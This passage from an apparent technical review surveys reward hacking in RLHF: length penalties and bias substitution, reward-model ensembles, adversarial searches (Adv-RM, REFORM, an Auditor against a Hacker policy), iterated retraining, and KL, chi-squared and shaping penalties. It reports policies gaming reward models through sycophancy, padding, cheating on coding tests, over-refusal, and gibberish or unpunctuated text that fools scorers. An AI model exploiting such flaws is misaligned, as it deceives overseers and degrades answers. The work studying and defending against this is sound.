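Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from the same Skywork model that had rated gibberish highly, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

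| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence on trivia questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The larger penalty clearly did harm, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed it. The size of the harm is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the final trivia accuracy is 29% to 52%.

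It is more debatable whether this is substitution. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Overcorrection could explain most of that growth. Training without a penalty also added only 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers capped responses at 256, so there was little length bias to remove. Clear damage appeared only at the penalty that made answers much shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the policy's confident answers earned more reward, though they cite other studies in which reward models scored confident wording higher.

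The researchers also expected a link between length and sycophancy. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. Penalising length might therefore encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs.

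They cite PPO experiments by another group that support the same conclusion. With a length penalty, the win rates of three policies still declined late in training, and the policies became over-cautious and refused too much. The group gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty.

### What published repairs report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on repairs and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five had at least one setting in which quality fell, though for two of them the evidence comes from the survey's own re-test. Twelve reported better policies without measuring enough of the other features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the repair's effect on policy quality. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that all 30 repairs failed.

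They ask researchers who claim to have removed a bias to optimise a policy against the repaired reward model, using best-of-n or a short training run, and to report changes in real quality and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also ask for the spread of scores before and after the repair, and for results from at least two unrelated starting policies. If quality falls, the researchers should try weaker versions of the repair. If quality improves at partial strength, that would mean the full correction was too strong, but if it doesn't improve at any strength, that would suggest the feature carried useful information.

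A second theorem shows that the changes in quality and in the other features are enough to tell the outcomes apart, assuming researchers can measure true quality and have listed the unwanted features. Even a perfect result would rule out substitution only among the listed features.

### When a fixed test is enough

The impossibility result depends on the test responses coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they are sampled from that policy and β is known, a researcher can estimate the result of training without running it. The researcher weights each response in proportion to exp(reward/β), normalises the weights for each prompt, and uses the weighted averages to estimate the features and quality of the best policy.

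This works poorly when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely gives. In the toy example at the start of this report, one answer in 10,000 was worthless but scored 10. With β = 1, the best policy would give such answers about 57% of the time. A test with 1,000 samples would probably include none of them and would then miss the problem.

A better statistic can also reveal some failures without any training. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested post-hoc calibration on five reward models, using 64 responses per prompt. With all prompts pooled, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On a set of maths problems, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The misleading result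 came partly from pooling the prompts, and the within-prompt correlation is just as easy to calculate from fixed data.

A repair that Fein, Lamparth and others had proposed earlier did better on the same test. It removes the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. For four reward models, the repaired version's choices beat the original's 51.5% to 54.4% of the time, but for the fifth they did so only 46.2% of the time. The re-test didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, so it can't show whether either repair caused substitution.

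The best evidence for repairing rewards comes from policies trained on the repaired versions. One method derived from ODIN keeps a length score but learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so it can still reward detail when a question calls for it. GPT-4o judged answers from a policy trained on this reward with PPO better in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's better in 28%, with the rest tied. The new policy's answers were also shorter (228 tokens against 261).

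*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows that a policy can exploit what remains of a length bias and still improve. It trained policies on maths using scores from a frozen critic, a network that rates each attempt, and corrected those scores for length at four strengths. Responses became 35.2% shorter with no correction and 33.6% longer with full correction. The policy trained with full correction still reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME competition, up from 21.2% before training and above the 25.0% peak of PPO trained with every answer labelled. A change in length on its own is therefore poor evidence of harm. However, the 29.2% is a best score, and the paper also warns that using the corrected scores directly as the reward "loses the policy".

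*BiasReducer* comes closer to the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for. It trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on an original and an edited reward model, then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the policies' quality, verbosity and sycophancy. The edited rewards reduced verbosity and sycophancy while preserving quality. The ratings cover two of the three features on the minimum list but omit confidence, the feature that rose in the length-penalty runs. A general quality rating might not register a small increase in confidence.

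## Several reward models, and retraining on the failures they reveal

Correcting a reward model's preference for length or bold type only works once someone has identified that preference. An *ensemble*, a group of reward models that all score the same response, can help detect errors nobody has identified. Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds should agree on ordinary responses and disagree on strange ones, because the comparisons provide little information about strange responses. A high score from only one model therefore deserves less trust.

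Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Several of the 16 were probably about equally good, so this isn't alarming by itself. However, the reward models' rankings diverged further on responses from a policy that had been optimised against one of them.

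### Three ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

mean rule: reward = average score

minimum rule: reward = lowest score

variance rule: reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

The table applies them to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule |
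|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 4, 3, 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Odd response that fools one model | 9, 2, 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −2.3 |
| Odd response that fools all three | 9, 9, 8 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

Under the mean rule, one badly mistaken model is enough to rank the odd response above the good answer. The other two rules reject the odd response, but no rule helps when all three models make the same mistake.

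The minimum and variance rules also require the models' scores to be on the same scale, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so each model's scores for a given prompt can be shifted by a different constant without changing the loss. If the third model scored all responses to this prompt 10 points higher, its ranking would be the same, but the variance rule would rank the response that one model overrates (−0.1) above the good answer (−1.8). Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training comparison towards zero.

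### How far ensembles help

Early evidence for ensembles was encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five small reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments it flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

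Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and variance rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Their ensembles of five did best when each member came from a different pretraining run. In best-of-n summarisation, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little, and the mean was usually best or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller models on summarisation, which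 may be why they looked so good in the earlier experiments, where most of the reward models were tiny.

With PPO, gold scores still sometimes fell as the training reward rose. A separate judge, PaLM 2, revealed more of these declines than the larger reward model did. That reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

### Errors that every member shares

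Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns the policies had learned despite the ensemble. In the helpfulness task, about half of the trained policy's answers used a list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original became about twice as long. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

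In each case, policies trained on the individual reward models learned the same behavior. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline responses. But far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then makes the estimated uncertainty too low.

A larger ensemble doesn't remove a bias that its members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the policy trained on the ensemble converges to the one that the gold reward would produce. If the members share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best under the biased average. Panels of judges have the same limit when the judges' errors are correlated.

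### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models also takes about five times as much compute to run as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute needed by giving one reward model three separate output layers, and got results similar to three full models.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merged several reward models into one. They fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model with slightly different settings, then averaged each weight across the copies. Averaging weights would normally ruin a neural network, but copies that share their pretraining stay close enough for it to work. In their tests, a merged model was at least as accurate as the copies were on average. It also memorised fewer wrong labels than an ensemble did, because each copy memorises them in a different way and averaging weakens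 whatever the copies don't share.

A summarisation policy trained on a merged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the study's preference judge. Merging more models, up to ten, delayed the collapse in quality but didn't prevent it. Merging also requires models with the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of such models are less diverse than ensembles of models with different pretraining.

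### Adv-RM: searching for disagreement

Instead of using disagreement to lower rewards during training, a developer can use it to find a reward model's mistakes and correct them beforehand. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. They train an attacking policy with reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. With both models' scores put on a common scale, the attacker's reward is:

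if the target's score is above a threshold: target's score − λ × second model's score

otherwise: target's score − a large constant

The threshold is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. With λ = 8, a response that scores 2 on the target and −1 on the second model gets 2 + 8 = 10, while a response that scores 2 on both gets 2 − 16 = −14.

Each part of this design matters. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the full method succeeded 92.9% of the time, where success meant finding a response that scored above average on the target and nearly two standard deviations below average on the gold model. Without the threshold, it never succeeded, presumably because the attacker could earn rewards by writing text that both models scored low. With equal weights on the two models, it succeeded 16.4% of the time, since the attacker could then look for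 good responses that the target merely scored higher than the other model did.

The same simulation raises a doubt about the variance rule. On the starting policy's ordinary responses, disagreement between the two reward models had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score, so penalising it there would mostly add noise. On the attacker's responses, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement seems to be a reliable sign of a bad response only when it is unusually large.

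### Attacks on three large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues used a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to attack three reward models that were near the top of the original RewardBench. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, judged 50 pairs for each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking response higher and the annotators preferred the other one.

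| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary policy, overtrained | Swapping words for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other.

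These attacks are closer to what a policy might really produce than the nonsense strings that Zhang and colleagues found, though Zhang's search needed only the target's score and no second reward model. The attacks are still more extreme than the results of ordinary training. The overtrained policies in the table had trained on the target three times as long as was best for quality. In the simulation, such policies often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

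### Turning the attacks into training data

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues keep only attacks that beat the threshold and cause unusually large disagreement. Each attack becomes the rejected answer in a new comparison. The preferred answer is a response from the starting policy that the target scored above average. The pairs are labeled automatically, with no human check. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

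They retrained reward models with 8 billion parameters, not the three large models in the table. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary reward models. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. In the simulation, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The repaired model scored 84.0 on RewardBench and the ordinary one 83.3, so the benchmark scores barely reflected the difference in training.

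The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, three times as much as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them. Like an ensemble, the method can miss responses that both reward models overrate, because the attacker is not rewarded for writing them. Such shared errors are more likely if the two models have the same design and training data. In the simulation, the models differed only in the order of their training data.

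### REFORM: letting the reward model guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, need no second reward model. Their method, REFORM, starts from a policy whose responses should be bad because it learned from preference data with the labels reversed. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks the one with the highest value of

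reward model's score for the text so far + α × log-probability of the token

The second term keeps the text fluent. The result should be a bad response that scores too high. Reversing the process, with a policy trained on the correct labels, produces good responses that score too low.

The policy that wrote a response determines its label. This avoids human labelling, but steering a good policy towards low scores could sometimes make its response bad, and the label would then be wrong because the response deserved its low score. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check samples, and most seemed to belong to the intended class. They suggest that developers who can afford it have people label the examples instead.

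They applied the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already found easiest, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. They kept only the new responses that reversed the reward model's ranking. The added pairs increased the training data by about 10%, whereas RRM, which attaches responses to the wrong prompts, made the training data eight times as large.

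For the held-out test, Llama 3 70B altered responses in ways the search had not been told to look for, by padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, the repaired reward models lost less accuracy on these responses than ordinary reward models or those trained with RRM, though not when the change was capitalisation. On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset (three of 512 test pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another (nine of 512). Policies trained on the repaired reward model were about as good as before or slightly better, but the study doesn't report how long they could train before reward hacking began.

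### Adversarial Reward Auditing: leaving the reward model alone

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the flawed reward model unchanged and trains a separate detector, the Auditor, to identify responses that exploit it. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. An opposing policy, the Hacker, is rewarded both for a high score from the reward model and for a high probability from the Auditor. Training alternates between the two. The Auditor also continues to train on old exploits that it missed, so that it doesn't lose the ability to detect them.

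The genuine examples are preferred responses from the original data, checked against a measure for each task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses may be good, so the method needs a way to select the suspicious ones. It uses

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 7, so that G = (7 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 2. If C is 0.9, the suspicion is only 0.2, and the Hacker's response may be better. If C is 0.2, the suspicion is 1.6, and the response becomes an example of an exploit.

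No person labels these examples either. The labels seem good enough, because training an Auditor on exploits confirmed by task measures did not improve detection (the average AUROC was 0.80, against 0.82 with these labels).

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

reward = reward model's score × (Auditor's probability)^γ

On a test set of high-scoring responses, the Auditor assigned an average probability of being genuine of 0.89 to genuine responses and 0.21 to exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine response at that average would keep 79% of its score, and an exploit would keep 4%. The formula works only for positive scores, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise it.

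The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing coding tests by cheating.

| Method | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble, mean rule | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
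| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor also preserved almost all of PPO's gain in helpfulness and slightly improved success on held-out coding tests. The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative, because both methods learned from the same Hacker. Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to its checking throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually get around a one-time repair. But the Auditor is also frozen during policy training, so a policy could get around it too. Its advantage may instead come from having faced an opponent that was trying to evade it, which the retrained reward model never did.

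Another possible weakness of the detection test is that the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor could have learned partly to recognise who wrote a response. That can't fully explain its results, because an Auditor that relied only on authorship would also have suppressed the trained policy's good answers.

### Do the repairs cover failures nobody found?

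All three methods can train only on the failures their searches find, and a policy may find others. Bukharin and colleagues reran the same attack on the repaired model, which can't show whether other failures remain. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this more directly by training 3-billion-parameter reward models against some kinds of attack and then attacking them with other kinds.

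They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 that every tested model answered correctly. Three of the attacks edited a rejected answer step by step until it outscored the right one. The first used typos and moved or deleted words, the second used token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradients, and the third used plausible word swaps proposed by another language model. The fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the right answer and succeeded if the score rose. The table gives the success rates.

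| Reward model trained against | Typos | Gradient swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Typos | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% |
| Gradient swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All three, plus small changes to token representations | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against others, but plausible swaps, which no model was trained against, still succeeded almost every time. The combined training raised the average number of edits these swaps needed from 49 to 83. The search could try up to 131,000 edited versions of each answer, so a high success rate doesn't mean that an ordinary policy would find the same flaws.

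Tamber and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B policies on ordinary and repaired reward models. When the policies were trained with the weaker of two KL penalties, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the one from the moderately repaired model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one from the ordinary model in 42.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. The policies trained on repaired models also drifted less from their starting point.

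In a different test of unseen failures, Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on one kind of exploit and used it against the other two.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked nearly as well against the length exploit as one trained on length. Protection against gaming was much weaker unless the Auditor had been trained on gaming. Suppressing one exploit didn't strengthen the other two, so there was no sign of the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

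Repairs therefore seem to extend to failures that resemble the ones in training and much less to unfamiliar ones. Ordinary policy training also tests the reward model on unseen failures, because the policy can adopt whatever behavior earns reward. In that test, Adv-RM delayed reward hacking considerably, which is useful when a developer can stop training before the hacking starts.

### Retraining on what the policy writes now

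A developer can let a policy find the reward model's failures, rather than guess them in advance, and then label the policy's new responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested how best to do this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a gold reward model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and optimised a policy on it. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million.

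In the first round, gold scores became negative once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergence, however the researchers combined the data. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a mixed sample of fixed size, helped less. Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, although with larger reward models, ensembles performed nearly as well as training on all the comparisons.

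Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. A better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy damaged by a worse one, partly because by then the policy's responses vary too little for training to find better ones.

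Repeated labelling and retraining takes a lot of labour and compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a lighter update, in which the reward model also receives the policy's internal activations and each round trains only a small added component to use them.

Fresh responses also need correct labels. In the four-round study, the gold model that supplied the labels also measured success, so the labels were right by definition. In RLAIF, an AI judge would supply the labels, and if it accepted invented refusals, every round would teach the reward model to accept them too. The policy also gains some influence over its future rewards, because it writes the responses that the next reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this loop as a game between the policy and the reward model, and adds a penalty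 based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining on the policy's responses.

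## Penalties on drift and on sharp reward peaks

Retraining a reward model requires fresh, correct labels. A developer can instead leave the reward model unchanged and make its errors harder for the policy to reach. The standard method is a KL penalty of strength β on drift from the starting policy. So far, this penalty has kept a planted goblin habit mostly confined to its training prompt, but none of the four strengths tested stopped a policy from hacking a fine-tuned judge. The best possible policy under such a penalty has a simple formula, which shows how much protection to expect.

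### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of response y, and π(y) the trained policy's. Training maximises

(average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Now define a policy π* that weights each response by its reward, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

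β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. The earlier formula for how a small bonus raises the odds of a goblin mention is a special case of this one.

In the toy example, one answer in 10,000 has a true quality of −5 but a score of 10. Weighting each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its score, raises the average score of the ordinary answers from 0 to 1/β. At β = 1, the bad answers have a total weight of 0.0001 × exp(10) = 2.20, and the ordinary answers have a total weight of exp(0.5) = 1.65. The bad answers therefore get 57% of the probability.

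| β | Worthless answers | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 5.9% | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 57% | 6.1 | −2.4 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

True quality peaks at about 0.44, near β = 1.85, and then collapses. The safe range of β depends on the reward model's worst errors. If the worthless answers scored 20 instead of 10, they would already make up 66% of responses at β = 2.

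Best-of-n did much better on the same example, with a true quality of 2.66 at n = 400. Choosing the best of n samples can make a response at most n times as likely, whereas the best policy at β = 1 makes the worthless answers about 5,700 times as likely. A real training run may stop well before reaching that policy, which is one reason weak penalties often seem to work.

### Errors with heavy tails

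Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can fail completely when the reward model's error, the difference between the proxy reward and true quality, is *heavy-tailed*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are not.

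Suppose the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct one, copy the starting policy but raise the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. If the starting policy scored above t with probability p, the KL divergence is approximately

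(c/t) × log((c/t)/p)

With c = 10 and a power-law tail of p = 1/t³, this is 0.16 at t = 1,000 and 0.0025 at t = 100,000. With an exponential tail, p = exp(−t), it is close to 10 at both thresholds.

The new policy differs from the old one in only a tiny share of its responses. If true quality is light-tailed, the average true quality is therefore no higher than before, while the proxy reward can be arbitrarily large. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

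Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, meet the condition. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The highest-scoring string they found in a separate search scored only about two points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. A model that reads texts of limited length has a maximum possible score, so the practical question is whether its scores resemble a heavy tail over the range a policy can reach.

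Light-tailed errors alone do not make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality has no upper bound. They doubt that real errors are independent. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but adds a lot of normally distributed noise to mediocre ones. Nearly all answers above a high enough score will then be mediocre ones whose scores were raised by noise. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

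In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the gibberish attack on the Skywork reward model with a KL penalty and found that the scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. But those scores came from a policy trained to attack the reward model, and the theorem is about the starting policy, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training meets the condition.

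### Charging more for rare responses

A KL penalty is cheap to exploit because its charge for making a response k times likelier grows only with log k. The chi-squared divergence, written χ², charges in proportion to k:

χ²(π, π₀) = average under π of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)

For a response that becomes 1,000 times likelier, the KL term is 6.9 and the χ² term is 999.

*Correlated Proxies* gives a theoretical reason to prefer the second. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the starting policy's responses, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward. Then every policy satisfies

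true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. Maximising this lower bound is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The bound holds however large individual errors are, because large errors lower ρ.

Under this kind of penalty, the best policy weights each response by the amount its reward exceeds some threshold, and drops everything below it. The weight grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. In the toy example, ρ is 0.989 and the recommended λ is about 0.15. At that λ, the best policy gives worthless answers 3.8% of the time. Its mean proxy reward is 2.7 and its true quality is 2.1, nearly five times the peak true quality under the KL penalty.

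The measured advantage is much smaller for language models. *Correlated Proxies* trained policies against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold scorer, with five runs per setting.

| Training | Median gold score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, best strength | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty, best strength | 16.94 | 0.07 |

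Both penalties prevented the collapse. The χ² penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters to a developer who can't measure true quality and so can't find the best strength.

For agents that take many steps, it also matters whether the penalty applies to changes in the agent's actions or in the situations it reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes in each dose pushed patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached improved on the starting policy, but penalising changes in the doses never did, whichever divergence was used. The two approaches are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response.

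Zhang and colleagues studied a wider family, the Rényi divergences, which includes log(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting one of these divergences also limits the gain in proxy reward, even under a broad class of heavy tails. To test this, they made a proxy's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, whereas it rose and levelled off with a Rényi penalty. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but under heavy tails they created deliberately.

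The χ² method's weak point is that it relies on an estimated correlation. In the toy example, if the sample were too small to include any worthless answers, the estimated correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

### Rewards that level off

Instead of charging for drift, a developer can reduce what extreme scores are worth. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). It compares a response's score r with the score of a reference response from the starting model:

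new reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − reference score)))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats the reference. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training, and levels off at 1.

With a reference score of 0, an excellent answer in the toy example that scores 3 gets a new reward of 0.953, and a worthless answer that scores 10 gets 0.99995, so the worthless answer's lead shrinks from 7 points to 0.05. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 on the new scale, the best policy gives worthless answers about 0.3% of the time and has a true quality of about 1.5. But the transformation preserves the ranking of answers, so worthless answers still outscore almost everything else. At β = 0.01, they would again make up more than half of the responses.

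Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and a very small KL penalty, and compared PAR with other methods after one pass through the data. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified reward | 0.1% |
| ODIN (separate length score) | 0.0% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
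| WARM (five merged reward models) | 60.7% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The policy trained with ODIN wrote answers about four times as long as the starting model's, even though ODIN is supposed to remove the reward for length. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the scores.

PAR's benefit varied in further tests. With PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when trained on unmodified rewards but not when trained with PAR. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. PAR helped less with GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the cases above. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the critic, an extra network that PPO needs but GRPO doesn't. PAR mainly kept quality near its peak for longer and did little to improve the best checkpoint.

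Limiting rewards can cause misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. If the reward it receives levels off as losses grow, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Preferring flat peaks

KL and χ² penalties keep a policy close to its starting point even when moving away would improve it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policy move freely but steer it away from places where the reward changes sharply. If J is the policy's average proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, training maximises

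J − γ × ‖∇J‖²

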